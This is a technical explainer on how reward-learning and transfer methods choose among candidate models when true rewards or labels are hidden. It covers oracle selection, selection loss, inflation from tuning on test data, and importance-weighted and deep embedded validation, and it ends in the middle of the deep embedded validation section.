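# How reward learning methods can be validated when the true objective is hidden

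## What is there to validate when the true reward cannot be seen?

Reward learning methods are machine-learning methods that infer a goal from human feedback, for tasks where nobody can write the goal down as a formula. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program acts, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of it. Arcade games keep score automatically, but tidying a kitchen or answering honestly doesn't come with a score. Reward learning therefore starts from indirect evidence, which may be demonstrations, preferences, numerical evaluations, ratings or a mixture of these, according to *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026). The method uses this evidence to build a learned reward, a scoring function that stands in for the true reward (the objective people have). It then trains a policy, a rule that maps situations to actions, to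 score well on the learned reward.

Imitation learning is closely related to reward learning. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the standard definition, in which the agent sees recordings of an expert but no rewards. Some imitation methods copy the expert's actions without learning a reward. Whether or not a method learns a reward, its users end up with a trained model, or more often several dozen, and cannot measure the true reward to tell which is best and whether it is any good.

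### A robot, a reward model and a weak supervisor

In *Online World Modeling Enables Real-World Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observation*, Han, Nemekhbold and colleagues (2026) taught robot arms to push a block, to pick up an object and place it elsewhere, and to set a mug on a plate. Each arm received recorded observations of human-operated demonstrations, but not the operator's motor commands or any score for its own attempts. The method trains a network to give high values to changes seen in the demonstrations and low values to changes seen in the robot's past attempts. The robot plans actions that score well under this network and tries them, and the network updates on the result. This is inverse reinforcement learning, the recovery of a reward from behaviour. The problem is ill-posed because several reward functions can make the same behaviour optimal (*Principles of Robot Autonomy*,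 2026). For example, a reward for "block in the bin" and a reward for "gripper opens above the bin" fit a set of successful demonstrations equally well, and they give different values only when the block slips.

Some behaviours are hard to demonstrate and easy to recognise. For these, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, replaced demonstrations with comparisons. Contractors watched pairs of clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game, each one to two seconds long, and picked the clip they preferred. A neural network, the reward model, assigns a number to every moment of a clip. If $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the sums of those numbers over the two clips, the predicted probability that the person prefers clip 1 is

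$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1} + e^{R_2}}$$

Training adjusts the network to fit these predictions to the recorded choices. The predictions depend only on the difference between the sums. With a gap of 1, the predicted chance that the person picks the higher-scoring clip is 73%, and with a gap of 2 it is 88%. Meanwhile, the policy trains on the learned reward and supplies new clips for comparison. The experiments with real people took 30 minutes to five hours of human time.

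In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) studied a supervisor who knows less than the model it supervises, as a person would when judging a million lines of code from a superhuman program. They used a small language model in place of the person. They trained it on correct answers, had it label new examples, and then trained a much larger model on those labels, mistakes included. They also trained the large model on the correct answers to establish a ceiling. They measured success by the performance gap recovered (PGR), the share of the gap between the weak supervisor and the ceiling that the large model closes. If the supervisor is 60% accurate and the ceiling is 90%, a large model that reaches 75% has a PGR of one half. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) follows the same protocol with newer models.

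### Why every method needs a rule for choosing

These descriptions leave out the hyperparameters, which someone has to set before training. They include the learning rate (how far each update moves the model), the size of the network, the weight of one training objective against another, and when to stop. Different values produce different models, and even a single run produces many, since researchers save snapshots, called checkpoints, during training. In *Hyperparameter Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Paine, Paduraru and colleagues (2020) trained 256 policies for each task by varying settings such as these, and found that performance depended heavily on the values. Every model, checkpoint or configuration in such a pool is a candidate.

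In supervised learning, where every example has a correct label, researchers follow a standard validation routine. They fit each candidate model on training data, then compare the candidates on labelled validation data. They keep the validation data out of the fitting because a large network can memorise what it trains on. The winner may have done well partly by luck on the validation examples, which slightly inflates its score, so researchers finally score it on test data used in neither earlier step. Without labels, they cannot make the validation comparison.

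A method cannot avoid this problem by having no rule, because "take the last checkpoint of a run with default settings" is also a rule, and someone had to choose the defaults. Christiano and colleagues used settings that had worked on ordinary reinforcement learning tasks and adjusted only the exploration bonus. They used held-out comparisons, which any user of the method would have, to tune the penalty that discourages the reward model from memorising. The borrowed settings are a subtler matter because they rely on what other people learned from tasks with visible rewards.

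Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) made the general argument in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, which studies image classifiers that must work on kinds of pictures absent from their training. They wrote that choosing hyperparameters is a learning problem at least as hard as fitting the model, and that like any learning problem it needs assumptions about how the available data relate to the data that matter. Because those assumptions are part of what an algorithm proposes, they concluded that an algorithm without a way of choosing its hyperparameters is incomplete.

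### Training on the truth, choosing with it, scoring with it

A researcher can use true rewards and true labels to train a model, to choose between candidates, or to score the finished model. Only scoring is compatible with the claim that a method does not need them. A researcher can check whether they were used only for scoring by asking if the user would end up with the same model without them.

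The robot study fails that test for one of its two headline numbers, as Han and colleagues acknowledge. They never trained on success labels, but they used them afterwards to pick the best of the checkpoints saved every ten episodes. On pick-and-place, the best checkpoint succeeded in 82% of trials and the last one in 68%. They report the second figure as an estimate of what a user would get with no criterion for stopping, and they list practical stopping criteria as an open problem. Other studies use the true reward to choose hyperparameters. *A Comparison of Imitation Learning Algorithms for Bimanual Manipulation* (2024) evaluated each configuration of its imitation learners ten times during training, and used a search program to look for the hyperparameters that maximised the highest average reward among those evaluations.

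The comparison study comes closer to using the true reward only for scoring. The games and simulated robots had a true reward, which the researchers hid from the learner and used to measure the result. In a side experiment, they used the hidden reward instead of a person to answer the comparisons. This openly put the true reward back into training, to simulate a rater who never errs. No reward function existed for a backflip, so they could only show people the videos.

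Once researchers revise a method in response to its score, they are using the score to choose the method as well as to evaluate it. Burns and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that they evaluated against the correct answers many times while developing their methods. As a safeguard, they kept their largest model, GPT-4, and about half of the language tasks out of that process. Whether this was enough depends on the results for particular tasks. The situation is common, but most papers have no comparable footnote.

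*Hyperparameter Selection for Imitation Learning* (Hussenot, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2021) points out that tuning an imitation learner on the true reward is circular, because if that reward were available, one could train the policy on it directly and would not need imitation. *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models* (Perez, Kiela and Cho, 2021) found the same problem in work that claimed to teach language models a task from a handful of examples but used a large labelled validation set to choose the prompt's wording. Because those validation examples could have been used for training, the paper argues that a fair baseline for such a method is ordinary supervised learning on all the labels, training and validation together.

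A person might be willing to judge twenty finished robots but not the hundred thousand attempts needed for training. Their judgements could then be used to choose between robots, even though there would be too few to train them. But the method would then rely on twenty judgements as well as demonstrations, so the fair comparison is with other ways of using the same twenty judgements. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz took this approach when they allowed each algorithm 20 queries to the true labels and asked researchers to disclose when results were obtained this way.

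### Measuring a bad choice

Oracle selection means using the true reward or true labels to choose between candidates. A validator is any score used to make that choice, whether or not it depends on the true reward or labels. The term "validator" comes from Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2022), whose paper *Three New Validators and a Large-Scale Benchmark Ranking for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* is about models that learn from labelled examples of one kind and must work on unlabelled examples of another. They observed that in most papers in that field, researchers select checkpoints using the labels that the problem assumes are missing.

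The selection loss from relying on a validator is the true score of the best candidate minus the true score of the candidate chosen. The table shows this loss for three validators choosing among five robot policies, with all scores invented and given in percent.

| Candidate | True success rate | Validator P | Validator Q | Validator R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 62 | 58 | 45 | 93 |
| B | 81 | 77 | 80 | 99 |
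| C | 74 | 79 | 70 | 97 |
| D | 35 | 40 | 95 | 88 |
| E | 68 | 66 | 60 | 95 |
| Chosen | B (oracle selection) | C | D | B |
| Selection loss | 81 − 81 = 0 | 81 − 74 = 7 | 81 − 35 = 46 | 81 − 81 = 0 |

Picking at random would give an average success rate of 64%, an expected loss of 17 points. Validator P beats that comfortably. Validator Q does much worse than chance because it ranks the worst policy first, although it puts the other four in the right order. Musgrave and colleagues use an example of this kind to warn against judging validators by ordinary rank correlation, which is 1 when two orderings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated. If a validator orders $N$ candidates perfectly except that it moves the worst to the top, its rank correlation is $1 - 6/(N+1)$. That is 0 for the five policies here and 0.994 for a thousand, but in both cases the user selects the worst model.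 Something close to this happens on real hardware. Cowling (2026), in *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?*, found that the type of policy with the lowest error on held-out demonstrations succeeded in 3 of 110 attempts, mostly because the arm never left its rest position.

Researchers in offline reinforcement learning, which trains policies from logged data alone, call selection loss "regret". Paine and colleagues use a version called regret@k, for users who can try a shortlist of k candidates in the real world and keep the best. At k = 1, it equals the selection loss. At k = 2, even Validator Q's regret is zero, because its shortlist of D and B includes the best candidate.

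Computing a selection loss requires the true scores, so a user whose true reward is hidden will never learn their own loss. Researchers can instead take tasks with known rewards, hide the rewards from both learner and validator, and use them at the end to measure how good the choice was. Hussenot and colleagues did this with simulated control tasks, treating the built-in reward as the gold standard. The evidence applies to a new task only to the extent that it resembles the tasks tested.

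### Ranking candidates and certifying one

A low selection loss means that the chosen policy was nearly as good as the best in the pool, but the whole pool may have been poor. If all five policies had failed nine times in ten, a validator could still have picked the best of them with no loss. Ranking candidates is therefore different from certifying the chosen one, which means establishing that it meets some standard, such as success in at least 70% of attempts.

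Validators P and R in the table have different strengths. R ranks the policies in the correct order, but its scores are far too high. It gives 88 to a policy that fails two times in three, so its 99 for policy B offers little assurance that B performs well. P picks only the second-best policy, but its scores are all within five points of the true ones. Anyone who knew that could infer from P's score of 79 that policy C clears the 70% bar, but finding out how accurate P is requires true scores.

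Learned rewards are especially weak evidence for certifying that a policy works. In the comparison model above, adding the same constant to the reward at every moment does not change the predictions about clips of equal length, so the comparisons do not determine where zero is. Christiano and colleagues simply rescaled their learned rewards to an average of zero. A policy that earns 12 on such a scale looks better than one that earns 9, but a buyer cannot tell from either number whether the robot works.

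For many purposes, ranking policies is enough. Paine and colleagues say offline selection is mainly about finding the best policy or one near it, and much less about measuring its exact value. Medicine is a harder case. Tang and Wiens (2021), in *Model Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, chose between policies for treating sepsis by estimating the value of each from historical data, because trying untested treatments on patients could be dangerous. A hospital would also want to know whether the best of these policies improves on what its doctors already do. *A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) makes the same distinction, noting that deployment may call for an absolute measure of quality to assess its cost and danger.

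Ranking well and certifying well do not always go together, in practice or in invented tables. *Adapt or Calibrate?* (2026) examines confidence scores for models that answer medical questions. The scores rank a model's answers, and certifying means accepting only answers whose scores are high enough to keep the error rate within 20%. How well a score ranked the answers did not predict how many it could certify. A fixed confidence cut-off, which needs no labels, broke the 20% limit in 12 of the 28 cases where it accepted any answers. A cut-off with a statistical guarantee, which needs labelled answers to set, broke it in 1 of 20.

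## How does tuning against the truth inflate a result?

A researcher who trains 25 models, measures the true score of each and reports the highest will usually report a higher score than a user could get. Part of the excess is luck, because every measured score contains some noise and the highest is probably one that noise pushed up. The rest arises because the researcher chose the model using true scores, which the user will not have. Scoring the chosen model again on fresh test data removes only the part due to luck, since the model was still chosen using true scores.

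### The luckiest of many scores

Suppose 25 robot policies each succeed 70% of the time, and a researcher tries each one 200 times. The measured success rates will scatter around 70% with a standard deviation of about 3.2 points, and the highest will be about 76%. In another 200 trials, that policy would succeed around 70% of the time.

Roth (2026), in *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, measured this kind of inflation on 2,047 tabular datasets, each with a yes-or-no outcome to predict. Models were scored by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). Reporting the best of ten random seeds, which control the randomness in a training run, added 0.045 to the AUC on average. Choosing between model configurations by their test scores added 0.040. The gain from seeds vanished by 5,000 examples, since larger samples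 are less noisy. Part of the gain from configurations remained even at 100,000 examples, because some configurations really were better.

In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) trained 36,000 image and language classifiers to measure how much harm tuning on the test set does. In each run they sampled 30 configurations, then picked one by its validation score and one by its test score. Picking by test score added 0.1 to 0.2 points of accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, and 1.0 to 1.6 points on a paraphrase-detection task with much less data. On CIFAR-10, the two rules chose the same configuration in nearly half of the runs, and the ranking of the eight network designs did not change. The small advantage on CIFAR-10 was indistinguishable from noise on a new collection of similar photographs. They conclude that tuning on the test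 set is relatively benign when everyone in a comparison does it.

Luck can matter more when validation data are scarce. *Prompt-Space Meta-Learning Does Not Transfer Across Users* (2026) compared nine variants of a method for adapting a language model's prompt to its users. On average, accuracy was 0.094 lower in the final test than in validation. The variant with the best validation accuracy, 0.872, scored 0.755 in the test, below the median.

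The reassuring result from Fregonara and colleagues does not extend to hidden rewards, because it depended on a kind of validation set that users of reward learning don't have. Their validation and test examples came from the same pool and were correctly labeled, so a researcher could validate a method very well without looking at the test set.

### Choosing with information the user lacks

In the invented table of robot policies, ten thousand new trials of policy B would confirm its 81% success rate. But a user who relies on Validator P would end up with policy C, which succeeds 74% of the time, so the 81% figure overstates how well the method works for that user.

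A simple model shows how large this gap can be. Let $T$ be a candidate's true score, with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ across the settings that someone might try. Let $V$ be the validator's score, rescaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If the two are jointly normal with correlation $\rho$, then

$$T = \mu + \rho\,\sigma V + \sigma\sqrt{1-\rho^2}\;\varepsilon$$

where $\varepsilon$ is standard normal noise, independent of $V$. The user trains $k$ candidates with independently drawn settings and keeps the one with the highest $V$. Write $m(k)$ for the expected maximum of $k$ independent standard normal draws, which is 0.56 for two draws, 1.54 for ten, 1.97 for 25 and 2.51 for 100. The chosen candidate's $V$ averages $m(k)$. Its $\varepsilon$ averages zero, because the user chose without any information about it. The expected true score is therefore

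$$E[T_{\text{chosen}}] = \mu + \rho\, m(k)\, \sigma$$

Oracle selection is the case $\rho = 1$, so the expected selection loss is $(1-\rho)\,m(k)\,\sigma$. At $\rho = 0$ the user might as well pick at random, and if $\rho$ is negative, picking at random would be better.

Correlations vary widely in practice. In *A Generalisation Signal Need Not Be a Model-Selection Signal*, Nagarsekar, Bhat and colleagues (2026) trained 48 configurations at a time on biology problems and compared the models' ranking on validation data with their ranking on the data that mattered. The rank correlation, which is close to $\rho$ for normal variables, was between 0.44 and 0.77 for predicting molecular properties. It was 0.19 for predicting responses to drugs absent from training, and 0.01 and −0.10 for two protein tasks.

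### How two methods change places

Suppose method A has a mean true score of 70 across its settings, with a standard deviation of 2. Method B has a lower mean, 68, but a standard deviation of 5, so its results depend much more on the settings. With 25 candidates each, the formula gives these expected scores:

| | Random pick (ρ = 0) | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 0.6 | Oracle selection (ρ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
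| Method A (mean 70, σ 2) | 70.0 | 71.2 | 72.4 | 73.9 |
| Method B (mean 68, σ 5) | 68.0 | 70.9 | 73.9 | 77.8 |

A paper that used oracle selection would report that B beats A by almost four points. But a user whose validator has a correlation of 0.3 would do slightly better with A. B is better only when the correlation is above about 0.34.

Measurement noise adds the first kind of inflation to the second. Suppose the researcher measures B's true scores with noise that has a standard deviation of 3 points. The measured scores then have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{5^2+3^2}$, or about 5.8, and the highest of the 25 is 79.5 on average. The model with that score would average 76.4 on fresh test data, but the user with the weak validator still gets 70.9. Testing on fresh data therefore removes about three points of inflation and leaves more than five.

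Oracle selection therefore favours methods that are sensitive to their settings. With 25 candidates, each extra point of standard deviation adds almost two points to the score under oracle selection, but only 0.6 under a validator whose correlation with the true score is 0.3. These figures assume that scores are normally distributed, which real scores often aren't. A bad learning rate can ruin a model, while no setting lifts accuracy past some limit, so the best candidate may be less than $m(k)\,\sigma$ above the mean. A method may also come with a better validator than its rival, which would justify some sensitivity.

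Experiments have found the predicted pattern. *Realistic Evaluation of Test-Time Adaptation Algorithms* (2024) compared methods that adjust a trained model to new, unlabelled data. Simple methods, and those robust to changes in their hyperparameters, ranked higher when settings were chosen without target labels than when they were chosen with them (oracle selection).

Tuning can reverse a ranking even when everyone can see the reward. *On the consistency of hyper-parameter selection in value-based deep reinforcement learning* (Obando-Ceron, Araújo and colleagues, 2024) describes how a new algorithm, SiMPLe, beat the established Rainbow on Atari games when each could take only 100,000 actions. Other researchers then retuned Rainbow for that limit, and it overtook SiMPLe with no change to the algorithm. The retuning was legitimate because the games display a score, but a user whose reward is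 hidden could not have done it.

### Reversals in published results

The first large measurement of the information advantage came from image classification. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built DomainBed, a test suite that groups pictures by kind into domains and holds out one domain at a time for testing. They ran nine algorithms on seven datasets, with 20 random hyperparameter settings for each algorithm and test domain. They repeated the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in total. Choosing settings by accuracy on the test domain gave average scores about two points higher than choosing by accuracy on held-out pictures from the training domains. They used one part of the test domain to choose settings and another to score them, so luck does not explain the difference.

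Changing the selection rule also reversed the ranking of two methods. With validation on the training domains, ordinary training to minimise average error scored 67.0%, and invariant risk minimisation, which tries to learn only patterns that hold in every domain, scored 66.0%. With oracle selection, invariant risk minimisation led by 69.2% to 68.9%.

The whole reversal comes from one dataset, Colored MNIST, in which the relation between a digit's colour and its label changes between domains. On that dataset, oracle selection raised the invariant method's accuracy from 51.8% to 70.2%, but raised ordinary training's only from 52.0% to 58.5%. Averaged over the other six datasets, ordinary training led under both selection rules. With the right settings, the invariant method could evidently do much better than ordinary training on Colored MNIST, but validation on the training domains did not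 find those settings.

One remedy is to leave out one training domain at a time and choose the settings that do best on the domain left out. In DomainBed this did worse than plain validation, and ordinary training fell to 63.8%. In *When Source-Domain Validation Fails to Transfer*, Zaveri (2026) tried to improve on this method, using the true results on two datasets to devise a new rule. The rule shortlists 16 of 64 configurations by plain validation, then picks the one with the highest and most even accuracy on left-out domains. Applied unchanged to 14 new target domains, it gained 0.1 points on average over plain validation, with an uncertainty interval from −0.7 to 1.0, and did worse in nine of the 14. The test needed new domains because the rule had itself been tuned on the true results from the first two datasets.

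Zaveri's results also show a limit of the formula. On the eight tasks used to design the rule, average accuracy on left-out domains had a rank correlation of 0.82 with true accuracy and a selection loss of 2.1 points. Subtracting a penalty for uneven accuracy lowered the correlation to 0.75 and the loss to 1.2 points. Both can fall together because the correlation describes the whole pool, while the loss depends on the order of the few candidates at the top.

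Perez and colleagues measured how well prompts can be chosen for language models when the only labels available are the few examples the method is meant to learn from. They tested nine models on 41 kinds of fact, such as where a person was born, with five labelled examples and an average of 12 candidate wordings for each kind. They mainly used cross-validation, which holds out each example in turn and scores the wording on it, with the other four in the prompt. They also tried minimum description length, which scores each example with only the earlier ones in the prompt.

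Both validators chose wordings that were 5 to 7 points less accurate than the best wording. They closed only 20% to 40% of the gap between an average wording and the best one. That share equals $\rho$ in the formula above, so these validators performed as if their correlation with true quality were between 0.2 and 0.4. Some of the gap is probably luck, because the best wording was selected by its test accuracy. Raising the number of labelled examples to 40 brought no clear improvement.

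Perez and colleagues next tested ADAPET, which was then the leading few-shot method on SuperGLUE, a set of eight language tasks. They gave it 32 labelled examples and tried 16 combinations of its stopping point and one other training setting. The best combination averaged 77.2, a random one 73.9, and the one chosen by cross-validation 73.0. The cross-validation score put ADAPET below two older methods it had appeared to surpass, iPET at 76.8 and PET at 74.1. The comparison is not entirely even, because the older methods kept their published scores, and Perez and colleagues doubt that anyone designed such sophisticated methods without using validation results.

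Work on image models has since repeated these findings. Few-shot adapters fit a pretrained model to new categories using a handful of labelled pictures. *A Closer Look at the Few-Shot Adaptation of Large Vision-Language Models* (2023) reports that the leading adapters outperformed a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's fixed features, only with hyperparameters tuned on the target task.

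In *Benchmarking Few-shot Transferability of Pre-trained Models with Improved Evaluation Protocols*, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) drew ten tasks from a single set of satellite images, with one labelled picture per category, which left nothing to hold out for validation. The best learning rate for the main network differed between tasks by as much as a factor of 25. They propose combining the predictions of models trained with different settings instead of choosing one. Nine individual settings averaged 60.0% and the best reached 71.0%, while the combination reached 70.7%. Someone still has to decide which range of settings to combine, but the method's score now includes any performance it loses by being sensitive to them.

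### Oracle selection as a ceiling

Researchers still tune on test data, and some say so. *PEER pressure* (2025), which studies classifiers trained on a single domain, discloses that it followed earlier work in tuning its hyperparameters on the test data. It also repeats the comparison with validation sets that do not need the test domain, and reports that its method still performs best. According to *Enabling Validation for Robust Few-Shot Recognition* (2025), all but four of the methods in its comparison used the ImageNet test set for tuning.

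*Moment Alignment* (2025) defends selection on the test domain as more realistic, because practitioners are unlikely to deploy a model without checking it on at least a little data from that domain. That is often true, but a small labelled sample is a noisy validator, whose correlation with true performance is below 1, and its labels count among the method's inputs.

A better defence is that oracle selection measures a method's ceiling, the best result among the available candidates. *What Entropy-Based View Selection Cannot See* (2026) argues that an oracle selector "is not a method" but measures how much selection could improve, and that without this measurement nobody can tell whether a small gain is most of what was possible or very little of it. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also accept openly labelled oracle results for methods that do not yet have a selection rule, but they warn against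 comparing them with baselines tuned without the oracle. Since $m(k)$ grows with the number of candidates, ceilings are comparable only between pools of similar size.

If a method scores poorly even when tuned on the test set, that can show that better tuning would not be enough. *The Blending Ratio Is Not Where the Performance Is* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied classifiers that compare a picture with a blend of a text description of each category and the average of a few labelled pictures. Even with the blend's proportions tuned on the test set, these classifiers scored 1.9 and 1.5 points below two linear probes that needed no validation data, so a better way of choosing the proportions could not close the gap. It would also have gained little, since choosing them using only the few labelled pictures came within 0.9 points of the test-tuned score. Li, Wang and colleagues built the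 blended classifiers themselves, so the result concerns the general design and not any published system. A high score from tuning on the test set is much less conclusive, because users may have no way of finding the settings that produce it.

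## Can labelled examples from elsewhere be reweighted to stand in for the target?

People often have no labels for the target, the data a model must work on, but have them for similar data, called the source. A hospital may have labelled scans from its old machine but not its new one, and a software company may have checked answers to short programming questions but not to long ones. Choosing a model by its accuracy on the source is risky, partly because the source may contain a different mix of cases. Importance weighting corrects for this by giving more weight to labelled examples of kinds that are more common in the target than in the source. It needs only labelled source examples and a sample of unlabelled target examples.

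### Correcting the mix of easy and hard questions

Suppose a company has 1,000 labelled questions, 90% of them easy and 10% hard. It must choose a model for customers whose questions are 30% easy and 70% hard. The importance weight of an easy question is the share of easy questions among the customers' questions (the target) divided by their share among the labelled ones (the source), which is 0.3/0.9, or 1/3. The weight of a hard question is 0.7/0.1, or 7.

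| | Share of source | Share of target | Weight | Model A's error | Model B's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy questions | 90% | 30% | 1/3 | 5% | 10% |
| Hard questions | 10% | 70% | 7 | 40% | 25% |
| Unweighted average | | | | 8.5% | 11.5% |
| Weighted average | | | | 29.5% | 20.5% |

Model A has the lower error rate in unweighted validation. After weighting, its error rate is 0.9 × 1/3 × 5% + 0.1 × 7 × 40% = 29.5%, which is what customers would see. B's weighted error rate is 20.5%, so a company that ignored the weights would choose A and have an error rate nine points higher than with B.

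With two known kinds of question, the company could get the same answer by measuring the error on each kind and averaging the two errors according to how often customers ask each. Weights are more useful for pictures or paragraphs, which don't fall into a few countable kinds.

### Why the weighted error is right on average

Let $p(x)$ be the probability density of an input $x$ in the source and $q(x)$ its density in the target. The weight is the density ratio $w(x) = q(x)/p(x)$. Let $\ell$ be the loss on an example, such as 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one.

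Sugiyama, Krauledat and Müller (2007), in *Covariate Shift Adaptation by Importance Weighted Cross Validation*, assume that source and target differ only by covariate shift. This means that inputs occur with different frequencies, but the distribution of correct labels for any given input is the same in both. In the example, a question has the same right answer whoever asks it. A model's average loss on input $x$, written $\bar\ell(x)$, is then also the same in both, and

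$$E_{\text{source}}[w(x)\,\ell] = \int p(x)\,\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}\,\bar\ell(x)\,dx = \int q(x)\,\bar\ell(x)\,dx = E_{\text{target}}[\ell]$$

The source density cancels, so the average weighted loss on labelled source examples is an unbiased estimate of the target error. This holds for any loss and any model, provided the source density $p(x)$ is above zero wherever the target density $q(x)$ is.

Importance-weighted cross-validation (IWCV) uses this identity to choose hyperparameters. As in ordinary cross-validation, the user splits the labelled source data into parts and holds out each part in turn while training on the rest. The only change is to multiply each held-out example's loss by its weight before averaging. The user then picks the setting with the lowest average. If each part is a single example, the expected score equals the target error of a model trained on one fewer example.

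In one simulation, Sugiyama and colleagues fitted a straight line to a curve using 150 labelled points centred on 1, when the target points were centred on 2. They used cross-validation to choose an exponent for the training weights, between 0 (no correction) and 1 (full correction). Over 1,000 repetitions, the average target error was 0.077 with importance-weighted cross-validation (IWCV) and 0.356 with ordinary cross-validation. Using the best exponent in each repetition would have given an average of 0.069.

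The gains were smaller on real data. On 14 sets of brain recordings, with training and testing in different sessions, IWCV had an error 0.6 to 1.3 points lower than ordinary cross-validation on three sets and matched it on the other 11. Sugiyama and colleagues also cautioned that an unbiased estimate doesn't guarantee a good choice, because the estimate may vary a lot from sample to sample.

### How many labels the weighting uses up

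In the example, the 100 hard questions carry 70% of the total weight, so the result depends mainly on them. A common measure of the resulting loss of precision is the effective sample size, which is the number of labels divided by the mean squared weight. The mean squared weight is 0.9 × (1/3)² + 0.1 × 7² = 5, so 1,000 source labels are about as informative as 200 target labels.

This rule of thumb can be optimistic. A's mistakes fall mostly on the heavily weighted questions, so the standard error of its weighted error rate is 4.3 points, about the same as 110 target labels would give. If the two models make their mistakes independently, weighted validation picks the worse one about 3% of the time with 1,000 labels and about 30% of the time with 100.

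Cortes, Mansour and Mohri (2010), in *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting*, relate this cost to the distance between source and target. The mean squared weight is

$$E_{\text{source}}[w^2] = \int \frac{q(x)^2}{p(x)}\,dx = d_2(q\,\|\,p)$$

where $d_2$ is 2 raised to the power of the Rényi divergence of order 2, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. It equals 1 when the two distributions are identical. For losses between 0 and 1, the mean squared weighted loss is at most $d_2$, so the variance of an estimate from $n$ labels is at most $d_2/n$.

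The mean squared weight grows very fast with the distance between the two distributions. For two bell curves of equal width whose centres are $\delta$ standard deviations apart, it equals $e^{\delta^2}$. A thousand labels are worth 368 at a distance of one standard deviation, 18 at two and less than one at three. Small shifts in many features also add up. If 20 independent features each shift by half a standard deviation, the mean squared weight is about 148, and a thousand labels are worth seven.

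The simulation with the straight line had a mean squared weight of about 15, so its 150 labels were about as informative as ten from the target. IWCV still chose well because the candidates were so different that even a rough estimate could separate them. It would be much less useful for choosing between candidates a point or two apart.

Reweighting is especially difficult when the source is narrower than the target. If the source is much too narrow, a few extreme points dominate all the others. For bell curves, Cortes and colleagues show that the mean squared weight is infinite unless the source's standard deviation is more than about 0.71 times the target's. In a simulated classification task, a classifier trained with importance weights still had an error rate near 50% after 5,000 examples when this ratio was 0.3, but it learned quickly when the ratio was 0.75.

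Users often cap the largest weights or flatten all of them with an exponent below 1, accepting some bias in return for less noise. In Cortes and colleagues' simulation, capping made no difference until it affected the largest 1% of weights, and then it made the results worse. According to *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026), the best exponent depends on unknowns such as the severity of the shift and the noise in the labels. IWCV is a common way to choose the exponent, so the choice can suffer from the noise that flattening was meant to reduce.

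If the company can choose which questions to label, it can avoid most of the precision lost to reweighting. With 500 easy and 500 hard questions, the weights would be 0.6 and 1.4, the mean squared weight would be 1.16, and the 1,000 labels would give about as much precision as 860 labels from the target.

### When the source has no hard questions

If all 1,000 labelled questions are easy, the weight of a hard question is 0.7/0, which is undefined. The calculation never uses that weight, because the sample contains no hard questions, so the problem isn't visible. Each easy question gets a weight of 0.3/1, and model A's weighted error is 0.3 × 5% = 1.5%, when its true error is 29.5%.

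The weights should average 1 over the source, but these average 0.3, which is a warning sign. Many users divide by the total weight, which keeps a few large weights from inflating the estimate but also hides the warning. Here, dividing gives 5% for A and 10% for B, so the company again picks the worse model. Adjusting the weights can't help, because the labelled data contain no information about how either model performs on hard questions.

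### Estimating the weights

Sugiyama and colleagues assumed in their theory that the weights were known. In practice, users estimate them from unlabelled examples. The obvious method is to estimate the target and source densities separately and divide, but where the source density is low, small errors in estimating it become large errors in the ratio. Estimating the ratio directly has become the dominant approach, according to *Anytime PAC-Bayes for Constrained Density-Ratio Networks under Covariate Shift* (2026).

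One direct method is to train a classifier to tell source examples from target examples. If it sees $n_s$ source and $n_t$ target examples, the weight is

$$w(x) = \frac{n_s}{n_t}\cdot\frac{P(\text{target}\mid x)}{P(\text{source}\mid x)}$$

Suppose the company gives the classifier its 1,000 labelled questions, without the labels, and 1,000 questions from customers. Of the hard questions, 100 come from the source and 700 from the target, so a good classifier gives a hard question a 7/8 chance of coming from the target. The odds are 7 to 1, so the weight is 7, which is correct. Of the easy questions, 900 come from the source and 300 from the target, so the weight is 1/3.

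The guarantees are weaker for estimated weights than for known ones. *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026) notes that much of the existing theory assumes the weights are either bounded or known exactly. Estimating the weights also requires target examples, which may not exist before deployment. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (2026) presents importance-weighted cross-validation (IWCV) as the way to get unbiased validation under covariate shift, but tunes its own methods on source data alone, as a practitioner would have to before deployment.

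### Deep embedded validation

Photographs and computer-generated pictures of the same objects differ in so many details that a classifier can tell them apart almost perfectly. Weights computed from the pictures themselves are then extreme or undefined. *Towards Accurate Model Selection in Deep Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2019) proposes computing the weights from a model's features, the numbers a network derives from an input before its final decision. Many methods for adapting models to a new domain are designed to make these features similar in source and target, which should make the weights less extreme.

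Their method, deep embedded validation (DEV), works as follows:

1. Before training, set aside some labelled source examples for validation.
2. For one candidate model, compute the features of the source training examples, the source validation examples and the unlabelled target examples.
3. Train a small classifier to tell the source training features from the target features.
4. Use its odds to give each validation example a weight $w_i$, as in the formula above.
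5. Multiply the candidate's loss on each validation example, $\ell_i$, by the weight, and average.
6. Adjust the average with a control variate, a correction based on a quantity whose true mean is known.
7. Repeat for every candidate and choose the one with the lowest score.

The control variate uses the fact that correct weights average 1 over the source. If the average weight in the validation sample is above 1, the sample probably contains too many heavily weighted examples, and the weighted loss is probably too high as well. For $n$ validation examples, the score is

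$$\text{DEV} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\ell_i + \eta\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i - 1\right), \qquad \eta = -\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(w\ell,\,w)}{\mathrm{Var}(w)}$$

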